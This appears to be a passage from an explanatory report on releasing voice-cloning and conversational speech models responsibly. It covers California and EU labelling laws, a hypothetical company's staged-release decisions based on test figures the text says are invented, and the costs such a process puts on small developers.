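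California's governor signed two laws on independent checks of AI on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own rules before national and international standards had settled. The audits cover compliance with state law, so they would not determine whether a voice-cloning model is too dangerous to publish.

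The last step depends largely on other organisations. A developer can tell banks that a new model defeats their voice checks, give detector companies samples before launch, and publish its estimate of when similar models will run on home computers, but it can't make a bank stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. If releasing the weights would give fraudsters a new capability and banks are unprepared, the developer has good reason to wait. If fraudsters already have an equivalent model, waiting achieves little, and banks need the warning immediately.

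### Guidance and law

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and campaign groups, published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023. The guidance is voluntary and varies with how capable a model is and how the developer plans to release it. For the most capable new models, it advises starting with staged rollouts and restricted access.

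The laws now in force carry penalties, but they deal mainly with labelling what a model produces. The two that matter most for speech developers are Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act, which both began to apply on 2 August 2026. The California law began as a 2024 bill, SB 942, and the state has amended it twice, through AB 853 in 2025 and SB 1000 in September 2026.

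| Subject | EU, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Generated speech | The provider must add a machine-readable mark that software can detect | The provider must add a hidden mark that identifies the provider, the system, the time and the clip |
| Talking to an AI | The provider must make sure people know, unless it is obvious | Not covered |
| Deepfakes | Whoever uses the system, other than for personal purposes, must disclose them | No visible or audible label required |
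| Small developers | Covered, though fines take their size into account | Covered since 30 September 2026 |
| Published weights | Covered, even under open-source licences | Covered, with duties for download sites from January 2027 |
| The speaker's consent to cloning | Not covered | Not covered |

Developers whose systems were already on the EU market had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that retrains someone else's system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. Anyone who offered a fine-tuned VibeVoice as a commercial product would therefore have to mark its output. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's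 Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply. The code encourages developers that publish a model without a finished product around it to build in marking, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. That would help with voice models, since the people who build products on them may not add it.

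California's law originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (August 2026). SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use, probably including a hobbyist who makes a text-to-speech model. Each violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a new violation.

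Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out further duties for developers that license a system to others. A developer that learns that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or send a formal notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. If the licensee does neither, the developer must tell the state's attorney general. The developer doesn't have to look for violations. A company that publishes weights for anonymous download will rarely know who has altered them, so these duties will mostly affect business customers.

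From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will also bar download sites from knowingly offering a generative system that leaves out the hidden mark. This could eventually remove some unmarked cloning models from the best-known sites. The effect will depend largely on how courts interpret "knowingly" and how they treat weights whose watermark comes from a separate program that users can delete.

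The text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, fits voice fraud awkwardly in several ways:

- **The mark has to hold a lot.** Each clip needs a unique identifier, or a link to one. AudioSeal's 16-bit message has only 65,536 possible values, so a busy service would run out within days. It would need a longer watermark or a label attached to the file, and a phone call doesn't carry file labels.
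- **Phone companies have no duty to look for it.** Large online platforms must check for marks from 2027, but the Act exempts telecommunications services, which carry the calls that grandparents answer.
- **Identity checks may be a problem.** The Act forbids providers to make access depend on personal information beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Read literally, that could prevent a host from demanding a consent recording or a customer's real name. Lawmakers probably meant to protect privacy, and a court might read the clause more narrowly, but a cloning service should take legal advice.
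- **Assistive technology is exempt until 2029.** This spares systems designed mainly for people with disabilities, such as a patient's replacement voice. A developer that falsely claims the exemption risks a $50,000 penalty.

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so automated callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them. Regulators can use the ruling to punish a business or a political campaign, but it does little to stop a fraudster who is already breaking the law and is hard to find.

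A developer that marks its audio could obey all these rules and still offer voice cloning to anyone who ticks a box. The steps that would protect the person being imitated, such as checking consent and comparing the model with free tools, remain largely voluntary.

### One company, two systems

Suppose a company has built a voice-cloning model with 7 billion weights and a conversational system with a trillion. The test results here are invented.

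A responsible release process would begin with the cloning model. Testers would play copies of a speaker's voice over the phone to people who know the speaker, making 100 calls for each combination of tool and sample.

| Sample used for the copy | Accepted as real, best free tool | Accepted as real, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 clean seconds | 60 of 100 | 63 of 100 |
| 3 noisy seconds | 20 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

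The difference of 3 could easily be due to chance, unlike the difference of 25. The new model therefore gives little extra help to someone imitating a broadcaster, but a lot to someone who has only a voicemail greeting to work from. Its weights would fit on an ordinary laptop, so once they were public, the cost of running the model would not prevent misuse.

As a compromise, the product team suggests publishing the model with preset voices and withholding the encoder that processes new ones. The reviewers give a copy without the encoder to three engineers, who build a working substitute in three weeks for $4,000. The company decides to publish nothing. It hosts the model for speech clinics, where a clinician can vouch for each patient, and later for dubbing studios that it has vetted. Each speaker has to read a random sentence live, unless a clinician confirms that they can't.

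The conversational system could make thousands of scam calls at once, though it can't imitate a relative because its voices are preset. In a test with volunteers who have agreed to receive fake calls, it persuades 35 out of 100 to read out a made-up security code, compared with 15 out of 100 for a system assembled from free parts.

The model's weights fill 500 gigabytes, far more than any gaming card can hold. But eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each could hold them, and would cost about $14.40 an hour to rent. If that server could handle 50 calls at a time, each would cost about 29 cents an hour, much less than a human caller. The company therefore relies on the secrecy of the weights for protection, rather than their size, and spends money on guarding them.

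The danger comes from calls to people who didn't ask for them and may not realise that they are talking to a machine. The app carries less of this risk, because someone who opens it to practise Spanish knows what they are talking to. A responsible company would open the app to the public after a month of staff use and two months with a few thousand testers. It would let only approved businesses connect the system to phone lines, starting at 100 calls a day, and would require the system to introduce itself as an AI.

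| Decision | Cloning model | Conversational system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Clinics, then vetted studios | The public in an app; approved businesses by phone |
| Main safeguard | A live consent check or a clinician's word | Limits on outgoing calls |
| What would halt the next stage | An impersonation that passed the check | Complaints of scam calls from an approved account |
| When to reconsider publishing | When free tools do as well with noisy samples | Every four months, starting with a new comparison against open models |

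The company gives everyone access to its huge, expensive model but limits the small, cheap one to a few hundred people. If it had considered only running cost, it would probably have done the opposite, because restricting a model anyone could run would have seemed pointless.

These decisions will change as free tools improve. If a free tool reaches 45 out of 100 with noisy samples next year, keeping the cloning model private will protect hardly anyone. The company might then publish it for patients who want to keep their recordings at home, but it would first have to repeat the fine-tuning test and check the result against its absolute limit.

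### What it would cost a small developer

This process assumes a company with reviewers, lawyers and staff on call overnight. Kokoro's developer trained a useful speech model for about $1,000, which is less than a single listening test with a few hundred paid volunteers would cost. OpenAI's safety overhaul in August 2026 added 20% to its computing overhead during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, which expected such costs to make it harder for new companies to compete. If only rich companies can afford a responsible release, requiring one would leave the market to them and hurt the small groups that build voices for languages the rich companies ignore.

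The effort should match the risk. A model with a few preset voices, no better than dozens of others, needs a short comparison with those models, a test of whether it can be retrained to clone voices, and a watermark. One person could do that in a week or two. The full process is for models that add something dangerous. Those are less likely to come from someone working alone at home, though Pocket TTS had only 100 million weights.

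A shared hosting body could handle much of the rest. Shevlane proposed a common platform for models from many developers. In a version for speech, each developer could upload its weights and set a price, while the host checks consent, marks the audio, keeps the logs, vets customers and answers complaints. If the host's safety staff cost $600,000 a year and 60 developers used it, each would pay $10,000 a year, though the host could instead charge the smallest developers a share of their sales. Running the models would cost little by comparison, judging by what hosting companies charged for Kokoro.

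Regulators already let companies share detection tools. According to Freshfields, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must make their watermark detectors work with one another's by 2 February 2027, and they can do this through a shared service that a group of signatories runs and opens to smaller firms. California lets a developer send users to someone else's verification tool. Sharing consent checks as well would be a fairly small step.

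A shared host would hold many developers' models and many people's voices, so a break-in there could do more damage than one at any single developer. The host would also decide which small developers reach the public, which is a lot of power for a body that large companies might end up funding. Developers should at least be able to appeal its decisions and take their models elsewhere.

It would also not help developers who want people to run their models at home, whether for privacy or on principle. Someone who trains a cloning model over a few weekends can upload the weights the evening it is finished, without dealing with any host. The download site is then the only organisation that can refuse. From January, California's law will give the site a reason to ask whether the model marks its audio, but not whose voices people will copy with it.
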